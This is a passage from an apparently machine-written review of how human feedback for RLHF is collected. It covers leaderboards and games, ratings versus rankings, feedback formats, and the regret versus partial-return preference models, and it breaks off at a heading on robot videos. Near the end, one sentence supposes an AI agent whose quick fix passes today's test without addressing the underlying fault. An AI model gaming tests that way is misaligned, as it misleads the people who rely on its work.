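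The results for the agents changed in the other direction. In the first analysis, none of the differences in performance was significant. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) then reported that competition significantly improved the agents (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01). According to the 2020 article, the comparison sorted agents by the game level they most often reached. That level is a result of the training, so the leaderboard may have affected both which agents fell into each category and how they scored within it. Because the simpler comparison showed no clear difference, the museum data offer only tentative support for leaderboards.

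Asking people to use facial expressions as well as key presses did not reduce the number of key presses. But it was associated with worse agents among female participants, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008), which key-press counts alone would not have shown. Making facial expressions may have distracted these participants from giving feedback with the keys.

Trainers' faces carried some information about their feedback. A neural network used two seconds of video around each key press to predict whether the feedback was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time for people with neither a leaderboard nor the instruction and 78% for people with both, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced the real key presses with these predictions, simulated agents from the group with both scored around 10 points, while agents that learned from the true direction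 of each press scored around 20. In the other three groups, learning from predicted feedback was only slightly better than learning from random feedback.

Success was hard to measure partly because trainers and researchers wanted different things. Most people first taught Mario to run to the right, which is the quickest way to finish a level and earns 100 points. Many then taught him tricks such as picking up mushrooms, which earn no points, and the new lessons interfered with the running. These agents' official scores fell, although their trainers may have been getting closer to what they wanted.

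### Games that produce data

A leaderboard adds competition to an existing task, whereas the computer scientist Luis von Ahn designed games in which playing well produces useful data. He called them "games with a purpose". *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), by von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, describes the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and type words for it. They can't communicate, and they score only when both enter the same word, which is easiest if they describe what is in the picture. The matching word then becomes a label for the picture.

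The scoring rule therefore rewards agreement between players, so a player gains nothing from typing at random. It also favours obvious words over precise ones, since two players are more likely to agree on "dog" than on the breed. To draw out more precise words, the game bans those that earlier pairs have already agreed on for the same picture.

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (2021) used a game to collect difficult test questions for AI systems. Players wrote yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge and earned points when a rival AI answered wrongly. They beat the AI 26.8% of the time before the designers added a display of each player's performance, and 35% of the time afterwards. The designers did not randomly assign players to the two versions, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the display. Players may have improved with practice, or weaker players may have left.

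Players can also beat the AI with a question that is ambiguous or has a wrong answer, so the designers had players check one another's questions. People later answered 94.1% of the finished set correctly, which suggests that most of the questions had clear answers. That figure reflects the whole collection process, including the checks, so it doesn't show how much the display contributed.

*RoboCade* (December 2025) applied similar ideas to robots. People control a real robot arm remotely to provide demonstrations for it to copy, rather than judging its behaviour. The interface adds sound effects, progress bars, badges and leaderboards. In a user study, beginners rated the game version 24% more enjoyable than a plain one. In a separate test, adding demonstrations from the game to a robot's training data raised the robot's success on ordinary target tasks by 16 to 56%.

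The second result shows that movements people make in a game can help robots learn other tasks. But the robots that improved had extra data to learn from, so the gain doesn't show that the badges and sounds made each demonstration better. The designers had also built the game tasks to resemble the target tasks, and that resemblance may matter more than the badges and sounds.

### Can rewards drive out good data?

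*When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) argues that systems for collecting human data rely too heavily on external rewards. It draws on a long-standing idea in psychology called crowding out, in which people rewarded for something they already find worthwhile may come to do it for the reward and care less about doing it well. Data platforms favour speed and volume, so contributors look for the quickest way to earn, which can now mean pasting in an answer from a language model. The paper recommends building on motives people already have, such as curiosity or the wish to be useful. It is a position paper and doesn't test its claim experimentally.

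People who saw the uncertainty graph may have given worse feedback, as happens with crowding out, but they hadn't lost interest. They pressed the keys far more often than anyone else, apparently chasing the wrong target. If a reward has replaced people's own motivation, the designer should reduce or remove it, but if people are chasing the wrong number, the designer can show them a better one.

Results from leaderboards are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Leaderboards are external rewards too, and neither the Facebook study nor the museum study found that they made agents worse. *RoboCade*'s beginners enjoyed the version with badges and rankings more than the plain one. Crowding out could still happen over a longer period, since museum visitors trained for 15 minutes and the appeal of a new game can fade. In the classic experiments on crowding out, the damage appears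 after the reward stops, but none of the studies above removed a display to see whether people carried on. None compared paid contributors with unpaid ones either, so they provide little evidence about money, the reward that most worries critics of data platforms.

These studies also measured quality in different ways. The TAMER experiments counted key presses and scored the finished agents, but did not check whether individual judgments were correct. *RoboCade*'s 24% measures only enjoyment, and its evidence of accuracy comes from the robots' success rates. The increase from 26.8% to 35% in *CommonsenseQA 2.0* measures how hard the questions were for one AI. Of these designs, the ESP Game came closest to rewarding accuracy, because a careless label usually failed to match the other player's and earned nothing. A designer can copy that rule when most people would give the same answer. It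 works less well for matters of taste, because a player who scores by agreeing with a stranger has a reason to hide an unusual preference.

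## Ratings against rankings: one pair of answers, two verdicts

Even when raters have no points to win, they can judge the same pair of answers differently depending on the question. In one interface, they see a single answer and score it, while in another they see two answers and choose the better one. If people had fixed opinions and the scale were fine enough, they would always choose the answer they had scored higher.

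Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and rankings of the same answers from people and from an AI. The two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs, but that figure depends heavily on how one counts ties.

### The experiment

The researchers gathered 5,200 instructions and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then gave 24,600 scores and made 46,500 choices between pairs of answers. The researchers also hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge 500 of those pairs. Thirteen people scored the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 other people compared the pairs. Four people judged each item. The researchers gave both groups the same guidelines, asking them to consider accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own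 impression.

To compare the formats, the researchers turned scores into preferences. If one answer scored 5 and the other 4, the first counted as preferred, and equal scores counted as a tie. People comparing pairs could also choose "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". The AI had no such option. The researchers asked it about every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

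Ratings and rankings counted as agreeing only if they gave the same result, so a tie in one and a winner in the other was a disagreement.

| Result for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

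Ratings and rankings disagreed in 59.4% of cases for people and 58% for the AI, mostly because one format produced a tie and the other didn't. Reversals were much rarer overall, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for the AI. Random choices would differ in 50%.

The scale probably produced many of the ties. About 80% of answers scored above 4, which left only three numbers to separate them. The researchers also combined three people's judgments on each item. When they measured agreement between raters, they averaged the three scores and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same when comparing formats, two answers with averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have received a 5 and counted as a tie.

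Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so ordinary disagreement between people also plays a part. In a separate check, a fourth person's comparison matched the combined verdict of the first three 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the two formats match about 63% of the time, so changing the format altered the verdict about as often as asking another person did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since three people's combined verdict should be more stable than one person's.

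The AI results are better evidence that the format matters, because the same model answered both questions with its randomness turned off. In a smaller test, GPT-4, a stronger model, still gave different results in the two formats for 50% of pairs.

### How a score and a choice come apart

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened. Answer A is a polished paragraph that gives the year as 1859, and answer B is a plain sentence that gives 1869. A rater who reads A alone doesn't think to check the date and gives it 5 out of 7. The same rater finds B a little short on detail and gives it 4. When the two answers appear side by side, the rater notices that the dates differ, looks them up, learns that digging began in 1859 and the canal opened in 1869, and picks B.

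The scores would teach a reward model to prefer A, while the comparison would teach it to prefer B. Here the comparison is more valid. But a comparison draws attention only to errors found in one answer and not the other. If both answers gave 1859, the rater would have no reason to look anything up.

Comparisons can also mislead raters. In one real case that Bansal and colleagues describe, the instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used each of two names only once. Neither answer contained a blank. Raters gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and gave the second 2, 1 and 2 because it broke almost every rule. Yet two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The people comparing had mostly judged the answers against each other instead of checking each one against the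 instruction, as the people giving scores had done.

In that case, raters chose the denser answer in the comparison but gave it the lower score. The paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, in which the denser answer scored higher but the more accurate one won the comparison. No single bias explains both. The cases come from 50 pairs for which raters wrote explanations, so they illustrate how reversals happen but don't show how common each cause is.

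The team also tried a hybrid in which raters saw both answers and scored each one. For 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different result from the separate scores. Seeing a second answer may therefore change a rater's judgment even when the rater still gives scores. A second round of separate scores would have shown how much of that 58% was ordinary inconsistency.

Some reversals are probably noise. When the same answer won in both formats, people's scores for the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 when the winners differed. This fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts more reversals among close pairs. Reversals may also mean that people form part of their preference while answering.

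### Which trained system looks better

The feedback format also affected which AI system appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People then compared these answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with a tie counting as half a win. The table gives the improvement over an ordinary Alpaca answer.

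| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By scoring them separately | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The system trained on comparisons was well ahead when answers were compared directly, but when they were scored separately, the other system led by 0.7 points. That is about four instructions out of 553, which is effectively a draw. Scores also produce more ties, and each tie pulls the win rate towards 50%, so we should expect scoring to shrink the gaps somewhat.

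The ranking of the two systems reversed more clearly when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and the team used a different kind of reward model. The system trained on scores then led 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave scores, and trailed 43.9% to 47.3% when the judge made comparisons. Scores and comparisons normally need different training formulas, so the researchers also checked whether the formula could be responsible. They converted the scores into preferences, trained both reward models with the same formula and saw the same pattern.

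An AI produced all the training labels, so the experiment shows how the format affects people as evaluators but doesn't test them as a source of training data. Developers still have reason to be careful, because a team that trains and tests with the same format is likely to conclude that it chose the right one. Testing with both formats would reveal the problem, and it would also cover two things that matter to users. Most people see one answer at a time, as in the scoring task, but they would still want to know about an error that shows up only in a comparison.

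### OpenAI's two screens

OpenAI had already combined ratings and rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors to judge answers. On the first screen, they gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. On the next screen, they ranked all the answers to the same prompt, usually between four and nine, and were encouraged to mark answers of similar quality as ties.

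The rankings trained the reward model, and the scores and yes-or-no judgments helped OpenAI assess its models. Ranking saves reading time, because a contractor reads each answer only once. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model fitted its training data too closely and predicted new judgments less well. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

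*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports two problems with training on scores. Two good raters often put answers in the same order but used the scale differently, so the team had to adjust for each person's habits. Scores also drifted during training as raters got used to the model's changing output. Comparisons avoid both problems, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still pick the same winner.

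Raters can also neglect the middle of a scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trained a model to ask research questions, more than 85% of the ratings on a five-point scale were 1 or 5, so the raters were in effect answering yes or no.

Putting the scoring screen first may influence the ranking. A contractor who has just given two answers a 5 and a 4 will probably rank them in that order, which would hide the kind of conflict that Bansal's team found by using separate groups. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) still uses this sequence, with raters scoring seven answers from 1 to 5, adding notes and then ranking them.

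### Are comparisons more reliable?

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 computer science students use both formats to judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset. In one task, the students scored single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither. They did the two tasks at different times with the items reshuffled, and two students judged each item.

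| Agreement between two students | Preferences from scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same result | 54% | 59% |
| Same result, or at least one tie | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparisons did slightly better on exact agreement, but slightly worse when a tie was counted as compatible with either winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that neither format gave clearly better data.

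The same student's verdicts in the two formats matched exactly in 60% of cases, and in 88% if a tie counts as compatible with a win. The remaining 12% were reversals, close to the 14.2% in Bansal's experiment. The two studies therefore differ mainly in how often one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

Few items divided the students in both formats, although an item that is ambiguous in itself should do so. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' judgments were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the task and the choice of raters than on the items. With two students per item, however, one careless answer can make an item look ambiguous, so chance could explain part of the low overlap.

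A study of Chinese painting gives stronger support to comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists to judge 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Five specialists covered each of three categories, such as landscapes. They scored every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs from their category.

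The team measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons provided more data, since each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one score on each quality. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced higher agreement in control tests that evened out the number of judgments and the number of experts.

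One of these tests converted the scores into preferences on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7% when the preferences came from scores. Ties on the five-point scale probably explain some of the gap, and the experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them. Even so, comparing helped because the experts used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although they had seen reference paintings for the score levels. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in only 10% of ratings, and another in 81%.

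AI judges show a similar advantage for comparisons. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models agreed on the better piece of advice 87.7% of the time when they compared candidates with a human-written reference, and 74.6% when they scored them separately. Comparisons also matched the majority of human raters more often, 73% of the time compared with 63–69% for separate scores. But those raters had ranked the advice, which is closer to comparing it than to scoring it separately.

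The evidence supports using comparisons to order similar items, particularly when raters use a scale in different ways. It doesn't establish that a single comparison is always more reliable than a single score, since the students were not clearly more reliable with either. They had to decide for themselves what "quality" meant, whereas the painting experts had detailed criteria, and using comparisons cannot make up for a vague question.

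Scores are better than comparisons for deciding whether an answer is acceptable at all, because a comparison of two harmful answers records only which one the rater preferred. Scores also allow comparison across groups. The painting experts never compared a landscape with a figure painting, so their choices could not place the two on a common scale. Zhao and colleagues solved this by fixing a few paintings at scores the experts agreed on and using the comparisons to position the rest.

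### What each format costs

The painting experts spent about 7 hours in total on scores and 108 hours on comparisons. Each comparison took somewhat longer than scoring a painting, but the main reason for the difference was the number of pairs. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 50 paintings need 50 scoring screens per expert but have 1,225 possible comparisons. The experts did half of these.

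Fewer comparisons would probably have been enough. In a trial with AI-generated choices, the ranking from 612 pairs was almost identical to the ranking from all 1,225, and the match had mostly levelled off well before 612.

A project with a fixed budget might also do better by hiring more people to give scores. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the full panel's ranking from comparisons. Three experts' scores took about an hour and a half in total and gave a ranking that correlated 0.910 with the full panel's ranking from scores. These figures measure stability within each format, and three experts will naturally match a panel of five better than one expert will. Still, they show that extra raters can make up for much of the noise in scores while taking less time than one expert's comparisons.

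The gap is smaller when each prompt has only a few answers. Five answers need five scores or ten comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for the AI's scores and $600 for its comparisons, partly because they asked about each pair in both orders.

### Yes or no, marked words and free text

Scores and comparisons both leave out what is wrong with an answer. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed feedback on AI-generated video descriptions is worth the effort. Participants, who received extra credit, watched up to 100 short video clips in 30 minutes and checked a one-sentence description of each. Half of the descriptions contained errors. Each person used one of four formats: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing them, or writing freely. The researchers removed 13 people with low scores and analyzed the remaining 136.

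Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing freely took longest, with no significant difference between them. Free text had the highest quality score overall, but in the last quarter of the session its quality fell below that of selecting or replacing words. Quality declined less with those two formats, perhaps because they kept directing attention to particular parts of the sentence.

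The quality score somewhat favours free text. It measures the share of a description's parts that a person handled correctly, and people who wrote freely or replaced words could earn extra credit for adding correct details. A yes-or-no answer could score only 0 or 1. The fall in quality within each format is therefore more informative than the differences between formats.

The researchers then used the feedback to train two AI models to judge whether a description matched its video.

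| Feedback used in training | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Selected words | 80% | 57% |
| Replaced words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the best results, but yes-or-no answers gave most of the improvement in much less time. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and gave equal or worse results. People may disagree about which words are wrong even when they agree that the sentence is wrong.

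These accuracy figures are tentative because the test set had only ten clips. The example prompts also included the rater's feedback alongside the description, and in the yes-or-no format that feedback contains the answer. If the test prompts did the same, the figures partly measure how well a model uses a rater's comment and are weaker evidence of how well it can judge a video alone.

Shahriari and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of free text with less effort by having a language model turn simpler feedback into full sentences. Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82% when the feedback was replaced words, but fell from 65% to 26% when it was yes-or-no answers. Those answers showed whether a description was wrong but not why, so the language model often invented the reason.

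Such results are difficult to compare across studies because the raters, material and scales all differ. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source tool for testing feedback formats under the same conditions. The tool shows recordings of an agent's behaviour, and researchers can switch on a rating slider, a drag-and-drop ranking, corrections, demonstrations or a brush for marking important parts of the image. It stores all responses in a common form and can train reward models on them. Researchers can also measure each format's accuracy by including recordings with a known reward, and its consistency by repeating earlier recordings. When the team published the tool, they had not yet tested it in a large user study.

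## Training raters to fit the model that learns from them

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices from rewards, but it doesn't specify how a rater values a stretch of behaviour, such as three moves of a delivery van. The algorithm's designer has to assume a rule for this, and if raters follow a different one, the algorithm may learn the wrong goal. Researchers usually respond by looking for a rule that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead chose a rule and changed the display, the training or the question to bring raters' choices closer to it.

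### Partial return and regret

Most algorithms, including the one Christiano and colleagues built, assume that raters go by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment on the screen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. It measures how much reward a segment gives up compared with the best possible behaviour:

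regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)]

Here V* is the largest total reward the agent can still collect from a given state. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, reaching the goal adds 10, and the agent starts five steps away. The agent does best by walking straight to the goal, so V*(start) is 10 − 5 = 5.

| | Three steps towards the goal | Three steps away from it |
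|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| Distance from the goal afterwards | 2 steps | 8 steps |
| V*(end) | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Regret | 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0 | 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6 |

A rater who judges by partial return has no reason to prefer either segment and picks each one half the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses regret instead, the rater picks the walk towards the goal 99.8% of the time. Regret resembles the advantage in COACH, but it compares an action with the best possible behaviour rather than the learner's current behaviour.

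Suppose the algorithm assumes that raters judge by regret, but they actually judge by partial return. The raters split evenly between the two segments, so the algorithm infers that walking away from the goal is as good a decision as walking towards it.

In the opposite case, raters judge by regret, but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm therefore attributes the gap of 6 to the rewards of the three steps, and might score each step towards the goal as 0 and each step away as −2. These numbers are the steps' advantages under the best possible behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm treats such advantages as rewards.

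Scores of +3 and +1 would fit the same choices equally well, because adding 3 to every step raises both three-step totals by 9. But an agent with those scores could collect reward forever by pacing back and forth, like Ho and colleagues' dog with its biscuits. Knox and colleagues proved that partial return has this ambiguity even when raters follow it perfectly. Comparisons in which one segment ends early can help, because the added constant doesn't cancel when the segments have different numbers of steps. Regret avoids the problem, because an added constant that changes the best behaviour also changes which segments have low regret.

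### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues tested which rule describes people better by teaching workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and both end the game. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The workers practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

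Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, but still only loosely. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made. When the researchers held the difference in partial return constant, people still tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's position.

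The choice of rule mattered most when data were scarce. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the algorithm that assumed regret learned near-optimal driving more often than the one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did. However, the partial-return algorithm relied on extra pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to resolve its ambiguity about constants. Without those pairs, it produced driving worse than random moves.

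### Five experiments

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even if people already lean towards regret, a developer may sometimes want raters to follow a less natural rule, such as partial return, because it makes learning easier. The developer could instead use an algorithm that assumes regret, but that algorithm has to estimate V* again whenever its reward estimate changes, whereas partial return only needs addition.

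The researchers ran three experiments and later added two follow-ups. All participants learned the scoring rules of a game before comparing segments, and the researchers did not steer the control group towards either rule. The table shows how many choices matched those the target rule would produce without noise. For the last column, the researchers divided the choices into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward from each set, and counted how often an agent using that reward came at least 90% of the way from random to optimal performance.

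| Intervention and target rule | Control group | Influenced group | Near-optimal agents more often than control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen: partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes, except a draw with the largest sets |
| Numbers on screen: regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training, same game: partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
| Training, same game: regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new game: partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
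| Training, new game: regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| New question: partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New question: regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
| New question, game with chance: change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
| New question, game with chance: regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In every game without chance, the control group's preferences matched the regret model more often than the partial return model, which supports the 2022 finding. This also left less room for interventions to bring preferences closer to the regret model.

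The last column is weaker evidence than the percentages, since the researchers judged it from graphs without significance tests.

### Showing raters the numbers

In the first experiment, the screen showed either each segment's score or its regret, which the researchers called "opportunity cost". They asked people "Which shows better behavior?" without telling them to use the numbers. People clearly used them anyway, and both shifts in their choices were statistically significant.

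The size of the effect is less certain because some of the difference between groups may come from the mix of pairs they judged. In a first round, 39 people saw partial return, 43 saw regret and 42, the control group, saw neither. A second round collected pairs in which one segment ended early. These made up 46% of all pairs in the partial-return group, 41% in the regret group and 21% in the control group.

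The larger, practical problem is that calculating either number requires the true reward, and a developer who already has it doesn't need raters to find it. A developer could display numbers based on a provisional estimate of the reward, but raters might then repeat the estimate's mistakes in their feedback. The researchers present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

### Teaching the rule

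In the training experiment, the rating screen no longer showed the numbers, and people learned to calculate one of them beforehand. They worked through three segments with feedback and then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. Those learning partial return were also told not to pick a path because the van looked likely to score more later, and those learning regret were told not to pick one merely for its score so far.

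Each group had ten people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, and each person judged 50 pairs. This time all three groups judged the same 500 pairs. Training increased conformity to both rules, but the wording of the question also differed between groups. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the people trained in partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?" The second question asks for arithmetic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording.

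Training people in partial return nevertheless produced poor agents. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a segment that ended early, so the algorithm often couldn't determine the constant. Adding 50 such pairs, labelled by a program that knew the true reward, improved the agents. Raters can follow the assumed rule closely and still provide poor data if the protocol shows them too few of the pairs the algorithm needs.

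Another possible explanation for the higher conformity is that the lessons simply taught people the game better. The researchers discarded 9 of 19 people in the control group for misunderstanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 in the group trained in regret. They reply that everyone in the analysis had passed the same comprehension test, and that better understanding should bring choices closer to both rules, whereas each kind of training produced the closest match to its own rule.

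In a follow-up to test whether the training carried over, ten people per group learned a rule in the van game and then judged a spaceship game with different scores. Training in partial return carried over well, but training in regret did not change how closely people followed that rule.

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game tired people out. On a scale where 7 means "very difficult", people trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They were also less confident that they could calculate the number they had been taught to work out. The differences were significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so trouble with the calculation may be a better explanation than tiredness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition,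 since the control groups came close to it without calculating anything.

### Rewording the question

Changing the question put to raters takes almost no effort and requires no lessons. The researchers asked nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage them to judge by partial return, and nine others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. Nine more answered "Which path do you prefer?"

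The question about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. The question about decision-making had no significant effect, although agents trained on the answers to it did somewhat better than the control group's. The same pattern appeared when people trained in regret moved to the spaceship game. Either the measure of conformity misses something useful in these choices, or the better agents are due to chance in small samples.

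Even the statistically significant result calls for caution, because the tests treat several hundred choices as independent evidence. Those choices came from only nine people per group, and one person's choices tend to resemble one another. The jumps of more than 20 points after training in partial return are harder to explain by a few people's habits. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for the question experiment, so the results describe raters who understood the game unusually well.

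The last experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. Chance separates a good decision from a good outcome. If the van is far from its destination, entering a tunnel is the best move, even if it comes out somewhere worse. Regret must then judge each move by its expected result:

regret of a move = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. The unlucky van therefore has zero regret. A third rule, change in expected return, uses what actually happened:

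change in expected return = sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end) − V*(start)

The unlucky van did badly by this rule. When chance plays no part, the rule is regret with the sign reversed, so the earlier experiments didn't need to distinguish the two.

Ten people per group answered the neutral question, the one about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to encourage people to choose by change in expected return. Neither new question significantly shifted choices towards its intended rule, but the "start with" question moved them significantly closer to regret. The researchers had chosen the previous experiment's questions by voting among themselves on which seemed likely to work. The tunnel result shows why a developer should test a wording on raters before using it.

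### Clarifying the question or changing the preference

Training people to make choices that fit an algorithm could make those choices less faithful to what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how a person uses their values to compare two segments. They don't try to alter the person's underlying reward function, meaning how much the person values each outcome. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing when judged by partial return, while buying a ticket was a bad decision when judged by regret. A person can hold both views without contradiction, and the researchers suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question because together they reveal more about the person's goals.

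This is a good reason to ask a more precise question. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves raters to decide whether to judge the decision or the result, and an algorithm can interpret their answers correctly if it is set up for the one they judged. But the interventions change the preference people express. After the training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained in regret averaged 6.3, and those trained in partial return averaged 4.2. People trained in partial return were often following an instruction rather than reporting their own view of which path was better.

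The experiments also can't show that people's goals stay the same, because the researchers supplied the goals along with the scoring rules. Someone judging a household robot has no table of points to consult. If that person forms part of a preference while answering, they may have no finished goal for the training to leave unchanged. A developer can reduce the risk by asking raters how far they agree with the rule, as these researchers did, and by publishing the exact question. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey, found that companies currently disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate such choices properly.

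### Beliefs about the agent, and language models

Regret also assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the segment ends. A rater who doubts this may prefer a cautious route to a faster one along a cliff edge, even though a perfect agent would take the fast route safely. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected their preferences, and the researchers were able to influence those beliefs. An interface could therefore tell raters how capable the agent is as well as which question to answer.

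For ordinary chatbot comparisons, the choice between partial return and regret makes little difference. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so V*(start) is the same for both and cancels out. If the task ends with the answer, V*(end) is zero, so both rules compare only the rewards for the answers. The rules can disagree when a rater judges part of a longer task, such as the first hour of an AI agent's work on a program. Partial return might favor an agent with a quick fix that passes today's test, while regret might favor one that has nothing to show yet but has found the underlying fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks, but they tested them only in grid games.

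*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) brought regret to language models by changing the algorithm. Its method, RePO, accounts for how the model that wrote a text was likely to continue it. The paper compares RePO with DPO, a widely used method that trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, a small model's win rate, corrected for answer length, was 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with DPO. A larger model's was 55.1% with RePO and 32.9% with DPO. KTO, a rival method based on a different theory of human choice, came close to RePO on that test and beat it on Arena-Hard.

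Kim and colleagues used a synthetic preference dataset for general answers, and for mathematics they marked correct solutions as better than incorrect ones, so none of the training preferences came from human raters. Their results support regret as a training formula, but they don't show whether people judge unfinished text by regret or could be trained to do so. To find out, researchers could show people the same half-finished agent tasks and ask some about immediate outcomes and others about decision-making.

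## Redesigned comparison screens for robot motion and long text

A rater can miss the difference between two options even when the question is clear. A robot may knock a can against the table for a fraction of a second, or a long answer may contain one wrong instruction halfway through. Three projects have redesigned the comparison screen to make such differences easier to find. Raters still say which option is better, but the screen gives them more help than two videos or two blocks of text alone.

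### Pointing out details in robot videos

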